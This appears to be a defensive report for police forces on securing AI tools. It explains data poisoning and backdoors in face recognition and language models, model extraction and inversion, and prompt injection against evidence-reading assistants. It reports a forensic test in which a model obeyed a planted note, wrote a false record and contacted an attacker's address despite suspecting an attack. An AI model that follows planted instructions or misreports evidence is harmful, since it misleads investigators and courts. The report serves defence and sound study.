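A detector's raw score of 0.93 doesn't mean a 93% chance that the file is fake. The examiner can tell the court how often the detector gives such a score to known fakes and how often to genuine files of the same kind. If nobody has tested the detector on that kind of file, the examiner should say so and leave the score out of the conclusion. The force needs to keep an untouched copy of the file so that a defence expert can repeat the test, perhaps with a newer detector.

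## Protecting training data and models from tampering and theft

A force can test a face matcher or a deepfake detector carefully and still miss a backdoor, because the model behaves normally until an input contains the trigger. To keep backdoors out, the force has to check where the model and its training data came from.

### Where police models and data come from

Few forces train a model from scratch. A supplier usually starts with a base model, which another company has trained on a very large general dataset, and fine-tunes it (trains it further) on examples of the police task. These examples may come from data brokers, contractors who label pictures, or forces themselves. Kiribuchi and colleagues assume that the owner of a typical AI system also retrains it from time to time on data from daily use, which for a force could include seized files and reports from the public.

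| Source | Who could alter it | What a force can check |
|---|---|---|
| Downloaded base model | Its developer, or someone who takes over the developer's account or publishes a lookalike | The publisher's signature |
| Web text used to train a language model | Anyone who can post online | Very little, except how the finished model behaves |
| Supplier's own examples | Its staff, labelling contractors and data sellers | Records of origin, and a sample of the examples |
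| Past crime records | Officers, records staff, or an intruder with a stolen login | Access logs and old backups |
| Seized material | The suspect before the seizure, and police staff after it | The hash taken on arrival, for later changes only |
| Public reports | Anyone, including people who use AI to write false ones in bulk | The sender, and whether other evidence agrees |

Oseni, Moustafa and colleagues (2020) note in *Security and Privacy for Artificial Intelligence* that poisoning is easy when an application trains on data from untrusted sources. By that measure, seized material and public reports are the worst training data, because some of the people who produce them have a reason to mislead the police. A force can avoid this risk by never training on either, but its tools may then learn less about new kinds of crime.

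Outsiders are much less likely to reach a face matcher's training data. *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* (2024) calls poisoning this data "far from feasible", since attackers often know nothing about the system they face. SINTRA, the surveillance research project, classes poisoning as an insider or supply-chain risk that stays dormant until the system is in use. A supplier's employee or contractor, perhaps one paid by a criminal group, is therefore more likely than an outsider to poison face recognition data.

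### How a backdoor gets into a model

SINTRA gives the example of a weapon detector that ignores armed people wearing a neon green sweater and red trousers. Someone could plant this behaviour in the detector.

1. The attacker chooses a trigger (the outfit) and a wrong answer ("no weapon").
2. They add pictures of armed people in that outfit to the training data, with the wrong label.
3. The developer trains the model on everything together. With *n* clean examples and *m* poisoned ones, training looks for the parameters θ that make this total as small as possible:

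   Σ *L*(θ, *xᵢ*, *yᵢ*) over the *n* clean examples + Σ *L*(θ, *x′ⱼ*, *y*\*) over the *m* poisoned ones

Here *L* is the error on one example, *yᵢ* is the correct label and *y*\* is the attacker's chosen label. The developer then tests the model on clean pictures and gets normal results. Later, somebody wearing the outfit carries a weapon past the camera.

The third step works because the two sums barely conflict. Hardly any clean picture contains the trigger, so the model can learn the false rule without getting the clean pictures wrong. Cruder poisoning, such as mislabelling weapons at random, does create a conflict. It is easier to notice because it lowers the accuracy that the developer measures.

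An attacker who can access the finished model file doesn't need the training data. Smith and Ingram describe attacks that edit a model's parameters directly. They also cite research on backdoors that activate when developers compress a large model to run on a small device. Rounding the parameters during compression triggers the bad behaviour, so a police force that tests only the full-size model before installing the compressed one could miss the backdoor.

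### Backdoors in face recognition

The main experiment with real objects is several years old. In *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020) photographed ten volunteers with and without seven items: sunglasses, a bandana, white tape, coloured stickers, two temporary face tattoos and clip-on earrings. They took 3,205 pictures. They then added some of the pictures showing one item to the training data, all labelled as the same person, and trained three face recognition models.

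With a quarter of its training data poisoned, one facial recognition model mistook people wearing any one of six items for the attacker's chosen person 98–100% of the time, yet still recognised people without the items almost perfectly. Earrings worked only 69% of the time because the models relied most on the centre of the face. The success rate for white tape fell to 81% on another model. The attacker didn't need to photograph anyone wearing the object, because training on pictures with the object edited in created a backdoor that the real object could trigger.

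Sunglasses are easy to buy and wouldn't look odd to an officer. But these models only had to distinguish between ten people, whereas a police matcher compares templates against a watchlist that wasn't part of its training data. The attacker also had to control 15–25% of the data. A supplier or a contractor who labels a large share of the pictures could do that, but a wanted person acting alone probably couldn't.

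The check for masks and photographs is vulnerable in the same way. *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods* (2025) describes how poisoned training data can make such a check accept one kind of spoof as a live face. The paper reports very little earlier research on the subject, so a buyer is unlikely to find a product that anyone has tested for this weakness.

### The 250-document study

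Researchers long assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of a language model's vast training text to poison the model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

The team trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The larger models were trained on over 20 times as much text as the smallest. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random words. The poisoning was meant to make a model produce gibberish after the trigger phrase but write normally otherwise. The team measured this using perplexity, which is high when each successive word is hard to predict. A rise of 50 indicated noticeable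 damage.

Poisoning the training data with 100 documents failed, but 250 raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size. Those 250 documents were 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. Larger models train on more clean text, but they also learn more from each example, and these two effects may roughly cancel out.

The same pattern held in fine-tuning, which is closer to what a police supplier does. The team taught a model with 8 billion parameters to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a similarly small number. In its experiments, poisoning 90 of 4,500 refusal examples (2%) made the attack work more than 90% of the time, and one dishonest contractor could write that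 many in a few days.

However, gibberish is a mild failure, and a force would notice it and stop using the tool. Anthropic cautions that nobody knows whether the result holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour, and that an attacker's main difficulty is getting documents into the training set. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

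### What the 2026 follow-ups found

Two later studies address those gaps. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a comment posted on a public web page ends up in training data. They simulated this on stored pages and posted nothing online. About 3.4% of pages had comments, 71.9% of planted comments survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those survived developers' quality filters. Together, these rates mean that a planted comment would reach the training data from about 0.13% of pages. Someone who wants 250 poisoned pages in the training data would therefore have to try roughly 190,000 pages, which automated commenting software could do. Text planted through online advertisements didn't reach the training data because web crawlers don't save it.

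In the second study, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 4 billion parameters and turned them into agents that type commands on a computer. The backdoor was much more harmful than one that produces gibberish, because it made the agent download and run a program from the attacker's server. The poisoned documents made up 0.1% of the training text, and all later training used clean data.

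One trigger was a file path containing a particular company's name, which the company's staff would type at work. With that trigger, the largest model ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test requests, compared with 51.9% for a model less than half the size and 13.1% for the smallest. A rare string of symbols, which the attacker would have to place where the agent would read it, worked on only 10.5% of requests. Documents that stated the false rule in ordinary prose worked far better than sample conversations that demonstrated it, and they are harder to filter out.

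A force might reasonably worry about a trigger made of its own name, since the name appears in its folders and letterheads, but the number of poisoned documents involved is large. Hu and colleagues used about 500,000. When they cut this to 2,500 and used the rare string, the command appeared on just 1.4% of requests, in a single trial. Placing 500,000 documents through comments alone would mean tampering with nearly 400 million pages, at Graf and colleagues' survival rate. The figure of 250 should therefore not be used as an estimate for dangerous behaviour in general.

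Results also differ on whether later clean training removes a backdoor. In Hu and colleagues' largest model, the attack's success rate was 92.0% after the first stage of clean training and 92.7% after the last. Graf and colleagues taught models to favour one company over a rival, and found that clean fine-tuning removed most of the effect, especially in larger models. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, clean training on people's preferences switched the backdoor off. The behaviours and methods tested differ too much to support a general rule, so a supplier's assurance that it has fine-tuned a downloaded model on clean data doesn't show that any backdoor is gone.

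### Crime records that reinforce themselves

Training data can also mislead a model when nobody has tampered with it. Predictive policing software uses past incidents to suggest where to send patrols. Officers then find crime where they patrol, and those discoveries go back into the software.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, represent this with an urn of coloured balls, one colour for each of two areas. Each day the software draws a ball, sends the only officer to that area and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, the software adds another ball of the same colour. Let *n*₁ and *n*₂ be the numbers of balls, and λ₁ and λ₂ the chances of finding a crime on a visit. The chance that the next new ball belongs to the first area is

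*n*₁λ₁ ÷ (*n*₁λ₁ + *n*₂λ₂)

Suppose the first area has a crime rate of 11% and the second 10%. If the first already has 60% of the balls, it will get 6.6 ÷ (6.6 + 4.0), or about 62%, of the new ones. Its share of both the balls and the patrols keeps growing. Ensign and colleagues proved that in the long run the officer goes only to the first area, although its crime rate is barely higher. If the two rates are equal, the patrols settle at a random split that depends on the records the software started with.

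They then ran the model with drug crime data from Oakland, California. Based on estimated drug use, the area with the most recorded incidents should have received 56.7% of the patrols divided between it and the area with the second most, but it ended up with all of them. Adding crimes that residents reported reduced the error but didn't remove it.

The proposed remedy is to discard some of the incidents that officers find on patrol. If the software sends officers to one area 90% of the time, it ignores 90% of the incidents they find there and 10% of those they find in the other area. Areas with equal crime rates then produce equal numbers of new records. In simulations, this brought patrols close to the right proportions in both the urn model and PredPol, a commercial product that several US cities used. The remedy assumes that officers and residents record crime at its true rate everywhere,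 which the researchers doubt.

Security checks can't detect skewed data caused by a force's own patrol pattern, because every record may be accurate, properly signed and from a known author. A test set taken from the same records won't reveal the skew either, because the test crimes also come from the places where officers were looking. A force needs outside evidence, such as victim surveys or hospital data. When a prediction goes wrong, it should also remember that the cause may be its patrol pattern rather than tampering, in which case searching for a culprit wastes time.

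### Copying a model through its answers

Model extraction, which builds a copy from a model's answers, usually gives only an approximate copy. For simple models, though, the copy can be exact. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, explain how this works for logistic regression, which gives each input a probability

*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*w*·*x* + *b*))

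The attacker knows the input *x* and wants the weights *w* and the constant *b*, which together define the model. Rearranging gives ln[*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)] = *w*·*x* + *b*, which is linear in *w* and *b*. A model with *d* inputs has *d* + 1 unknowns, so *d* + 1 queries are usually enough. For example, a model with two inputs might return 0.50 for (0, 0), 0.73 for (1, 0) and 0.12 for (0, 1). The left-hand sides are then about 0, 1 and −2, so *b* is 0 and the weights are 1 and −2.

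The team tried this and related methods on models they had trained through Amazon's and BigML's online services. They needed 650 to 4,013 queries to make copies that agreed with the originals on every test input, and the longest attack took 35 minutes. When a service returned only the final answer, without a probability, the attacks needed up to 100 times as many queries but still produced copies that agreed with the originals more than 99% of the time.

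Face matchers and weapon detectors take longer to copy because they have millions of parameters. *DivQAT* (2025) describes copying methods that generate their own query images and need millions of queries, and a simpler method that does well with random public images. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that an attacker needs fewer queries when a system explains its answers. According to *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026), researchers recovered part of the parameters of several large commercial language models that were in public use.

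An attacker with a copy of a model can calculate gradients and rehearse an evasion without leaving a trace in the force's logs, but how much this helps depends on the kind of copy. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) points out that a copy can perform well at the task without drawing the line between "match" and "no match" in the same place as the original. A wanted person's disguise might therefore fool such a copy but fail against the original. Stealing the actual model file removes this uncertainty because the file draws the line in the same place.

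### Recovering faces and identifying records

Model inversion uses a model's outputs to reconstruct the data behind them. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *Inverting Black-Box Face Recognition Systems via Zero-Order Optimization in Eigenface Space*, rebuilt people's faces from similarity scores alone. Their program represents a face with 1,024 numbers and starts with an average face. At each step it creates two versions of the face, one with a small random change and one with the opposite change. It submits both to the matcher to see how closely they resemble the target, then moves towards the version that scores higher. About 20,000 steps, or 40,000 queries, produce a recognisable colour picture.

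The team then replaced one real photograph with a rebuilt one in every same-person pair of a standard test. ArcFace, the model they had attacked, distinguished same-person pairs from different-person pairs with 99.78% accuracy, compared with 99.83% for real photographs. A different model, FaceNet, was 92% accurate with the rebuilt photographs and 99% with real ones. On a harder test with pictures taken at different ages, FaceNet's accuracy was 82%, compared with 92% for real photographs. The rebuilt faces therefore bear some real likeness to the people, but also contain some detail that fools only the attacked model.

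This attack is a risk in shared systems that return a score but not the photograph, for example when one country's police search another's records. An officer with access to the face database doesn't need the attack, because they can open the photograph. At one query a second, the attack would take about 11 hours for each face.

Membership inference relies on the model's confidence, which Smith and Ingram note is often higher for records it was trained on. In the best-known experiment, from 2017, Reza Shokri and colleagues tested models they had trained on shopping records through commercial services. Their attack was right 94% of the time for a model on Google's service and 74% for one on Amazon's, while guessing would be right 50% of the time.

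Such figures overstate how reliable the attack would be in practice, because half of the test records were in the training data. Suppose only 1% of the people an attacker asks about are in a force's dataset, and the attack is right 94% of the time for both members and outsiders. Then only about 14% of the people it names are actually in the data. The attack is more dangerous when the attacker already suspects a particular person. For example, a gang member might want to know whether an associate's voice was in a set of recordings from informants.

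Copying a model can expose its training data too. Tramèr and colleagues found that one type of model stores some of its training examples, so stealing the model revealed information about individual records.

### Stolen logins and exposed cameras

Offenders rarely need such methods to reach police data. In January 2025, WIRED reported that misconfigured Motorola license plate readers in the United States were leaking live video and records of passing vehicles online. In November 2025, Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate Flock Safety, whose plate readers thousands of US police agencies use. They objected that Flock didn't require customers to use multi-factor authentication, and cited evidence that thieves had stolen passwords for at least 35 customer accounts. Flock replied that nearly all its police customers had turned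 multi-factor authentication on.

The following month, 404 Media reported that at least 60 of Flock's cameras, which use AI to follow people, had been accessible online without a password. Anyone who found a camera's internet address could watch live video, download a month of recordings or change the settings.

The consequences of these incidents were at least as serious as those of the laboratory attacks, although none involved an attack on machine learning. Someone who can change a camera's settings doesn't need an adversarial patch. Someone with an officer's login to a plate reader network can look up where a former partner has driven, or check whether police are searching for their own car.

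An attacker who steals face templates from a biometric database may be able to use model inversion to reconstruct the faces. Several programs that Razzhigaev and colleagues compared can turn a full template back into a face, and the best of them reached 99.2% on a test where real photographs scored 99.8%. People also can't change their faces after a theft as they could a password. A force should therefore protect templates as carefully as photographs, even if its supplier says that it stores only templates and no pictures.

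### Checking where models and data came from

A provenance record for training data lists who supplied each batch and when, who labelled it, and any changes made since. SINTRA keeps logs that nobody can edit, covering every stage from the raw sensor data to the final output. Such records don't prevent poisoning, since a dishonest contractor's batch will still have an accurate entry. They are useful once someone finds a bad example, because the force or its supplier can then remove everything from the same source and retrain the model. A force can get these records only if its contract with the supplier provides for them.

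A developer can sign a model file, just as a camera signs a picture, so that a police force can detect tampering after release. The signature does not show whether the developer's training data was clean. A supplier that compresses or fine-tunes the model has to sign the new version too.

Files in some model formats can also run code as soon as someone opens them. Smith and Ingram recommend opening new models on an isolated machine first and turning on the safe-loading option that many AI toolkits offer. They warn that updating the toolkit isn't enough, because it may still switch to older, unsafe code when it loads an old model file.

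### How much a random check finds

Suppose a supplier has a million training records and someone has poisoned 250 of them. A reviewer picks 5,000 at random. Each poisoned record has a 0.5% chance of being in the sample, so the chance that all 250 escape is about

(1 − 0.005)²⁵⁰ = 0.29

One person checking a record a minute for two weeks would miss the attack completely 29% of the time, even if they recognised every poisoned record they saw. If they recognised only one in five, there would in effect be only 50 poisoned records to find.

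| Records checked | Chance of finding none, if reviewers recognise all 250 | Chance of finding none, if they recognise one in five |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 29% | 78% |
| 12,000 | 5% | 55% |
| 50,000 | Under 0.001% | 8% |

Random checks are less likely to catch a fixed number of poisoned records as a dataset grows. If 250 of a billion records are poisoned, a random sample of 5,000 would miss them all 99.9% of the time, yet Souly and colleagues' results suggest that the attack might work just as well as in a smaller dataset. A face recognition backdoor of the kind Wenger and colleagues tested is much easier to catch. If 15% of the pictures are poisoned, there is a more than 99% chance that a random sample of 30 will include at least one, although the reviewer has to know who is in the picture to spot the wrong name.

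Provenance records can make the same number of checks more effective. Suppose all 250 poisoned records came from one contractor, who supplied 10,000 of the million. If the force already doubts that contractor and spends its 5,000 checks there, it will almost certainly find some of the poisoned records, even if reviewers recognise only one in five. Spreading the checks evenly over all contractors has no such benefit. Only 50 would fall on that contractor's records, and the chance of missing every poisoned record would still be 29%, even if reviewers recognised each one they checked.

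### Testing and scanning the finished model

A force should hold back a set of clean test data that the supplier has never seen. The force can use it to check whether poisoning has damaged the model's general accuracy and to judge each update against a fixed standard, but it won't reveal a backdoor. In Hu and colleagues' study, the poisoned models scored 58.5% on standard tests, compared with 58.3% for the clean model, and they never produced the attacker's command in response to a set of ordinary requests.

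Tests in which disguised volunteers walk past a camera can also help detect backdoors. When the volunteers wear sunglasses, scarves or stickers, testers should record whom the system mistakes each person for, as well as whether it fails to recognise them. Ordinary disguises produce scattered errors, so if several people in the same sunglasses all match one stranger, the likely cause is a backdoor or a serious flaw, and the supplier should have to explain the result.

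Scanning programs look for a trigger directly, but a clear scan is weak evidence that a model is safe. Wenger and colleagues tried four well-known defences against their sunglasses and bandanas, and all performed poorly. The defences rely on poisoned pictures producing unusual activity inside the model, but a real object on a real face produced much the same activity as a clean picture. *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (Raj, Pal and Arora, 2025) describes a scanner for wearable triggers. On a compromised network, its top five candidates included the true trigger 74% of the time, compared with 56% for trying one object after another.

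Developers can also try to remove a backdoor without finding it, either by deleting the parts of the network that are barely active on clean pictures (pruning) or by training the model a little more on clean data. In *A general approach to enhance the survivability of backdoor attacks* (2024), pruning cut the success of a simple face recognition backdoor from 83% to 11%, and further training cut it to 3%. But the dataset had only 14 pictures of each person, and the model easily lost what it had learned. The paper mainly describes a way to build backdoors that survive this kind of cleaning, so a supplier can't assume cleaning will work against a capable attacker.

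### Limiting queries and access

A limit on queries slows copying and inversion. At 200 searches a day, rebuilding one face with 40,000 queries would take 200 days, but Tramèr and colleagues' shortest attack, which used 650 queries, would finish on the fourth day. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* addresses attackers who spread their queries over many accounts, so the force should look for patterns across users as well as count each user's searches. A limit also does nothing if the supplier sells the same model to other customers, who can query their own copies freely.

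Hiding or rounding scores makes each query less informative. Razzhigaev and colleagues' method depends on small differences between two scores, and coarse rounding would probably hide many of them. But forensic examiners need the exact score for court, so the force could show it to them and give everyone else a ranked list.

Access control would have prevented the camera exposures and made the stolen Flock passwords far less useful. At a minimum, every account needs a second proof of identity, no camera should be reachable from the open internet, and staff should be able to search only what their job requires. Insiders with authorised access are harder to stop. SINTRA's harbour system compares truck movements with the records that permit them, so that someone who alters the records can't make a theft look legitimate. A police force could similarly check each watchlist entry and deletion regularly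 against the case file that justifies it.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy puts a mathematical limit on how much a trained model can reveal about any one record. Let *M* be a training method that includes some randomness, and let *D* and *D′* be two datasets that are identical except for one record. The method is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible results,

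P[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × P[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + δ

When ε and δ are close to zero, training is almost as likely to produce the same model with the record as without it. The developer achieves this by limiting how much each example can influence each adjustment to the model, then adding random noise.

The definition of differential privacy limits membership inference. If an attack wrongly names a fraction *f* of the people outside the data as members, it can correctly name at most e^ε × *f* + δ of the people in it. Suppose *f* is 1% and δ is small enough to ignore. The attacker can then find at most 2.7% of members when ε is 1, and 20% when ε is 3. When ε is 8, the formula gives a figure far above 100%, so it sets no limit. A buyer therefore can't tell how much protection a supplier's differential privacy offers unless the supplier states ε.

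Differential privacy's guarantee covers one record, and a person may have many. If someone has 20 custody photographs in the data, an ε of 0.1 per photograph becomes 2 for the person. For the same reason, differential privacy offers little protection against poisoning with 250 records. Even with an ε of 0.01 per record, the combined ε is 2.5, so the poison could still make a bad result up to about 12 times (e^2.5) as likely.

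The noise also reduces accuracy, and the loss tends to be greatest for groups with few examples. In police data these might be rare offences or small ethnic minorities, so a force should ask for error rates by group before and after the noise is added. The method protects only what a model learned in training. It can't hide the templates in a face search, because the system has to store those without noise.

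## Securing language-model assistants that read evidence and public reports

A suspect can influence a police language model by writing a note on their own phone, because the force will give the phone's contents to the trained model. This is easier than poisoning the model's training data, which requires access to a supplier or to a great many web pages.

### What the assistants read

Some of these tools draft police reports. The US Justice Department's COPS Office described two of them, Draft One and Truleo, in January 2025. An officer uploads body-camera footage, the software transcribes the audio, and a language model writes a first draft from the transcript. The tools can't interpret the video, so officers have to describe aloud what they see. A small but growing number of Michigan police departments use AI to help write reports, according to ABC 10 News San Diego's *Police departments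 are turning to AI for help writing up their reports* (2026).

Other tools read evidence and messages from the public. Science & Technology in Policing's *Launch of PoliceAI* (2026) announced that up to ten forces would trial software that sorts, discloses and summarises digital evidence, along with AI that transcribes 999 and 101 calls and links related crime reports. PoliceAI also plans a "full exploration" of Microsoft Copilot, according to *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI)*.

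Much of what these tools read comes from suspects or strangers. The effects in the table are illustrations, not reported incidents.

| Tool | Whose words it reads | What planted text could do |
|---|---|---|
| Report drafting | The officer, the suspect, bystanders and anything else within earshot | Put a false statement into the draft |
| Phone or case-file summary | The suspect and anyone who has sent them a message | Leave out a payment, or point to an innocent person |
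| Disclosure assistant | Everyone whose documents are in the case file | Mark a document that would help the defence as irrelevant |
| Triage of calls and online reports | Any member of the public | Raise or lower the priority of a report |
| Office assistant with access to email and files | Anyone who can email the force | Send confidential material out of the force |

### Why a model may obey the evidence

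Databases once had a similar weakness. An attacker could type a command into a web form, and the database would run it. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries, which separate the command from the user's text so that the database never treats the text as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains why that remedy isn't available for language models.

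A language model predicts each token (a word or part of a word) from a single stream of text that includes the supplier's instructions, the officer's request and the evidence. Training can make the model more likely to follow the officer's request than an instruction in a seized file, but the model still uses both to predict the next token. David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", a helper that an outsider can trick into using its powers on their behalf, and thinks it likely that nobody will ever fully prevent such tricks.

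Planted text can be an instruction or a false claim. A note on a phone might say "leave out the payment to Dean", or that the payment to Dean was a software test. A detective would treat either as something to check, but a model may follow the instruction or believe the claim. A defence that looks for instructions will probably miss the claim.

### Tests on forensic software

Very few published studies have tested police or forensic tools in this way. The most direct test is *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* by Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues (2026). They put synthetic evidence on disk images, opened the images in Autopsy, a program for examining seized computers, and connected Autopsy to Gemma 4 12B, a small open-weight model. The model could search and read files but could not change the case. The team also planted text in each disk image and did not try to hide it.

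In one experiment, the planted note described two photographs of rhinoceroses as pictures of triceratopses. When the examiner asked whether the case contained any pictures classified as rhinos, the model answered no. The model couldn't check the photographs because the connection delivered every file as text. After the team added a way for it to view images, it reported that the note contradicted them, but this fix worked for only one of the two models the team tested.

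The other experiments gave the model more permissions. When it could write files, it left a false record on the examiner's workstation that described the seized disk as faulty and its data as unreliable. When it had network access, it contacted a web address named in the planted note, and this contact could alert a suspect that police were examining the device. The model's written reasoning before the contact included the possibility that the note was an attack, but it still followed the note's instructions.

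Each result comes from a single run. In wider testing, the attacks often failed because the model never opened the note, and larger models complied less often. The team tested no commercial product and found no benchmark for attacks carried in evidence. Their work shows that such attacks are possible, but a force can't use it to estimate how often one would succeed against the product it has bought.

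A commercial forensic product comes with the same built-in instructions for every customer, so a suspect who obtains a copy may be able to rehearse an attack on it without the police noticing.

### How often attacks succeed elsewhere

Researchers have tested general-purpose assistants much more thoroughly. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. Participants planted text in something the assistant would read, such as an email or a web page. In most scenarios, they had to make the assistant do something harmful without revealing this in its final answer. In one, they had to make it mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of a summary, which is close to what a suspect would want from an evidence summariser.

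About 3.2% of all attempts succeeded, with rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could see the conversation and knew which action they had to cause, so a suspect without this information would probably do worse. But successful attacks often worked on other models too. The organisers tried 44 attacks that had worked against Claude Opus 4.5 on each of the other models, and 44–81% succeeded, depending on the model. A suspect who doesn't know which model the police use could therefore practise on the most resistant one available to the public.

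The average was higher in *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, where an AI judge classed 19.6% of attacked runs as compromised. Attacks succeeded in 26.3% of runs with GPT-5 and 8.4% with the smaller GPT-5-Nano, so a buyer can't assume a more capable model is safer.

The hardest recent test comes from Google DeepMind's *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026). In each of 100 scenarios, 16 AI agents worked together, sharing notes and adjusting the planted text after each failure, for up to 320 tries between them. Gemini 4 Argon, the most resistant model, withstood the first 150 tries in 87 scenarios and all 320 in 66. Three open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, each withstood all 320 in only one scenario.

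The Gemini models ran without the separate defences that normally surround them, and the attackers only had to make them take a harmless action unrelated to the task. A model might be less likely to follow an obviously damaging command. That would do little to protect police summaries, since leaving out one message doesn't look damaging.

A force that wants to keep evidence on its own computers can do so with an open-weight model, but the open-weight models tested were far easier to mislead than the best commercial model. A force that chooses one for confidentiality needs stronger protection around it. It should also repeat its tests as the public models available to attackers improve. Gemini 4 Argon withstood 150 tries in every scenario when weaker Gemini models were attacking, but failed in 13 scenarios when the attacker was Gemini 4 Argon itself.

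### When a suspect plants many documents

A low success rate per document can still mean a high chance of success overall. Suppose a suspect plants 300 documents, each has a 1% chance of misleading the assistant, and the outcomes are independent. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.01)³⁰⁰ = 0.95

| Documents planted | If each succeeds 1% of the time | If each succeeds 0.1% of the time |
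|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% |

A defence that makes each document ten times less likely to work cuts the suspect's overall chance of success from 95% to 26%. To reduce it to 5%, the success rate per document would have to fall to about one in 5,800.

Three hundred copies of the same sentence will mostly succeed or fail together, so the chance that at least one succeeds could be not much above 1%. Varying the wording brings that chance closer to the table's figures. In the competition, successes rose roughly in line with attempts, and attackers showed no sign of running out of ideas.

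Attackers who get feedback can do better than the formula predicts. In Kurakin and colleagues' test, attacks on Gemini 4 Argon succeeded in 13% of scenarios after 150 tries. At a constant rate, they would have reached about 26% after 320 tries, but they reached 34%, perhaps because the agents learned from their failures. A suspect who plants files before an arrest gets no such feedback, and an examiner would notice 300 strange documents more easily than one.

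A force's own tests can't easily rule this out. Even if staff plant 300 varied test documents and none succeeds, the true success rate could still be close to 1%.

### Filters, warnings and trained resistance

The best side-by-side comparison of defences is *Beyond Instruction Override*, by Zhang, Bertran and colleagues at Amazon (2026). It tested seven defences with five models on 90 simulated tasks in offices, software projects and online marketplaces. The attacks interfered with the task in progress instead of giving the assistant a new one. For example, a buyer's complaint cited a false refund policy to seek $1,074.99 when the order record allowed $899.99. The police equivalent would be an attack that puts a wrong name or amount in a summary.

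| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.0% | 95.3% |
| Marking outside text as data | 15.6% | 98.7% |
| Repeating the user's request after each result | 10.4% | 98.5% |
| Filter that detects and removes planted text | 6.6% | 98.0% |
| The same filter, plus checks against a plan | 7.0% | 88.9% |
| Rules on which tools the assistant may use, and how | 15.4% | 74.9% |
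| Checking that trusted evidence supports each action | 9.8% | 78.9% |
| Tracking where each value came from (CaMeL) | 1.3% | 13.3% |

The filter offers the best balance in the table, but it's much better at finding commands than lies. With the filter on, 2.4% of attacks that told the assistant what to do succeeded, compared with 12.1% of those that misstated the facts. A suspect who writes "the payment was a test" is therefore more likely to get past it than one who writes "ignore the payment".

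Filters can also remove genuine evidence. This one cut legitimate material in 1.1–4.8% of the runs the researchers examined closely. In a police summary, that would cause the omission the force is trying to prevent. The filter should therefore flag a suspicious passage and send the original file to an examiner, who needs to see it anyway because a planted instruction is itself evidence. Simple lists of banned phrases are weaker still, as David C warns, because an attacker can reword a command in endless ways.

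Marking outside text as data did little here, although Microsoft researchers had earlier reported that it cut attack success from over 50% to below 2%. The difference may lie in the attacks, since a model instructed not to follow orders in a document can still believe the document's claims. Suppliers' figures can also be out of date. Kurakin and colleagues recount a 2025 study in which attackers who adapted their wording beat twelve published defences, raising success rates from nearly zero to more than 90%. A buyer should ask whether the testers could change their attacks after seeing the defence.

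Training a model to resist attacks helps most against crude ones and requires no extra work from officers. But in Google DeepMind's test, attacks succeeded against even the most resistant model in a third of the scenarios.

A simple improvement is to state in the request which record the assistant should use to answer each question. Zhang and colleagues did this in every task, for instance by naming the order record as the basis for refunds. An officer could tell the assistant to take payment details from the bank's records and never from notes on the phone. This doesn't help when the suspect's messages are the only source. If the suspect lied in them, police need independent evidence to find out, whether or not they use AI.

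### Separating reading from acting

A more reliable approach is to separate the part of the system that reads untrusted text from the part that can take actions. CaMeL, a design from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, works roughly this way.

1. A planning model sees only the user's request and writes out the steps.
2. A reading model, which has no tools, extracts details such as a date or an account number from the untrusted text.
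3. Ordinary software carries out the steps and keeps track of where each detail came from. It blocks an action if, say, the recipient of an email comes from an untrusted document.

A sentence in a seized file can't add a step to the plan, because the planning model never reads the file. Zhang and colleagues found that attacks almost never succeeded, but the assistant finished only 13.3% of ordinary tasks. Many of those tasks depended on details from documents that the assistant had to look up, so a system built for one narrow police job might complete more of its tasks.

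A force can get much of the benefit without CaMeL. An evidence summariser doesn't need to send email, search the internet or update the case-management system. It can run on a machine with no network connection and read-only access to a copy of one case. If an officer needs to act on the summary, they can do so in a different program.

Separation doesn't protect the summary. The reading model can still extract the wrong account number or leave out a message, and rules about actions won't prevent either error. The rhinoceros experiment, for example, succeeded with read-only access.

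### Narrow permissions and logs

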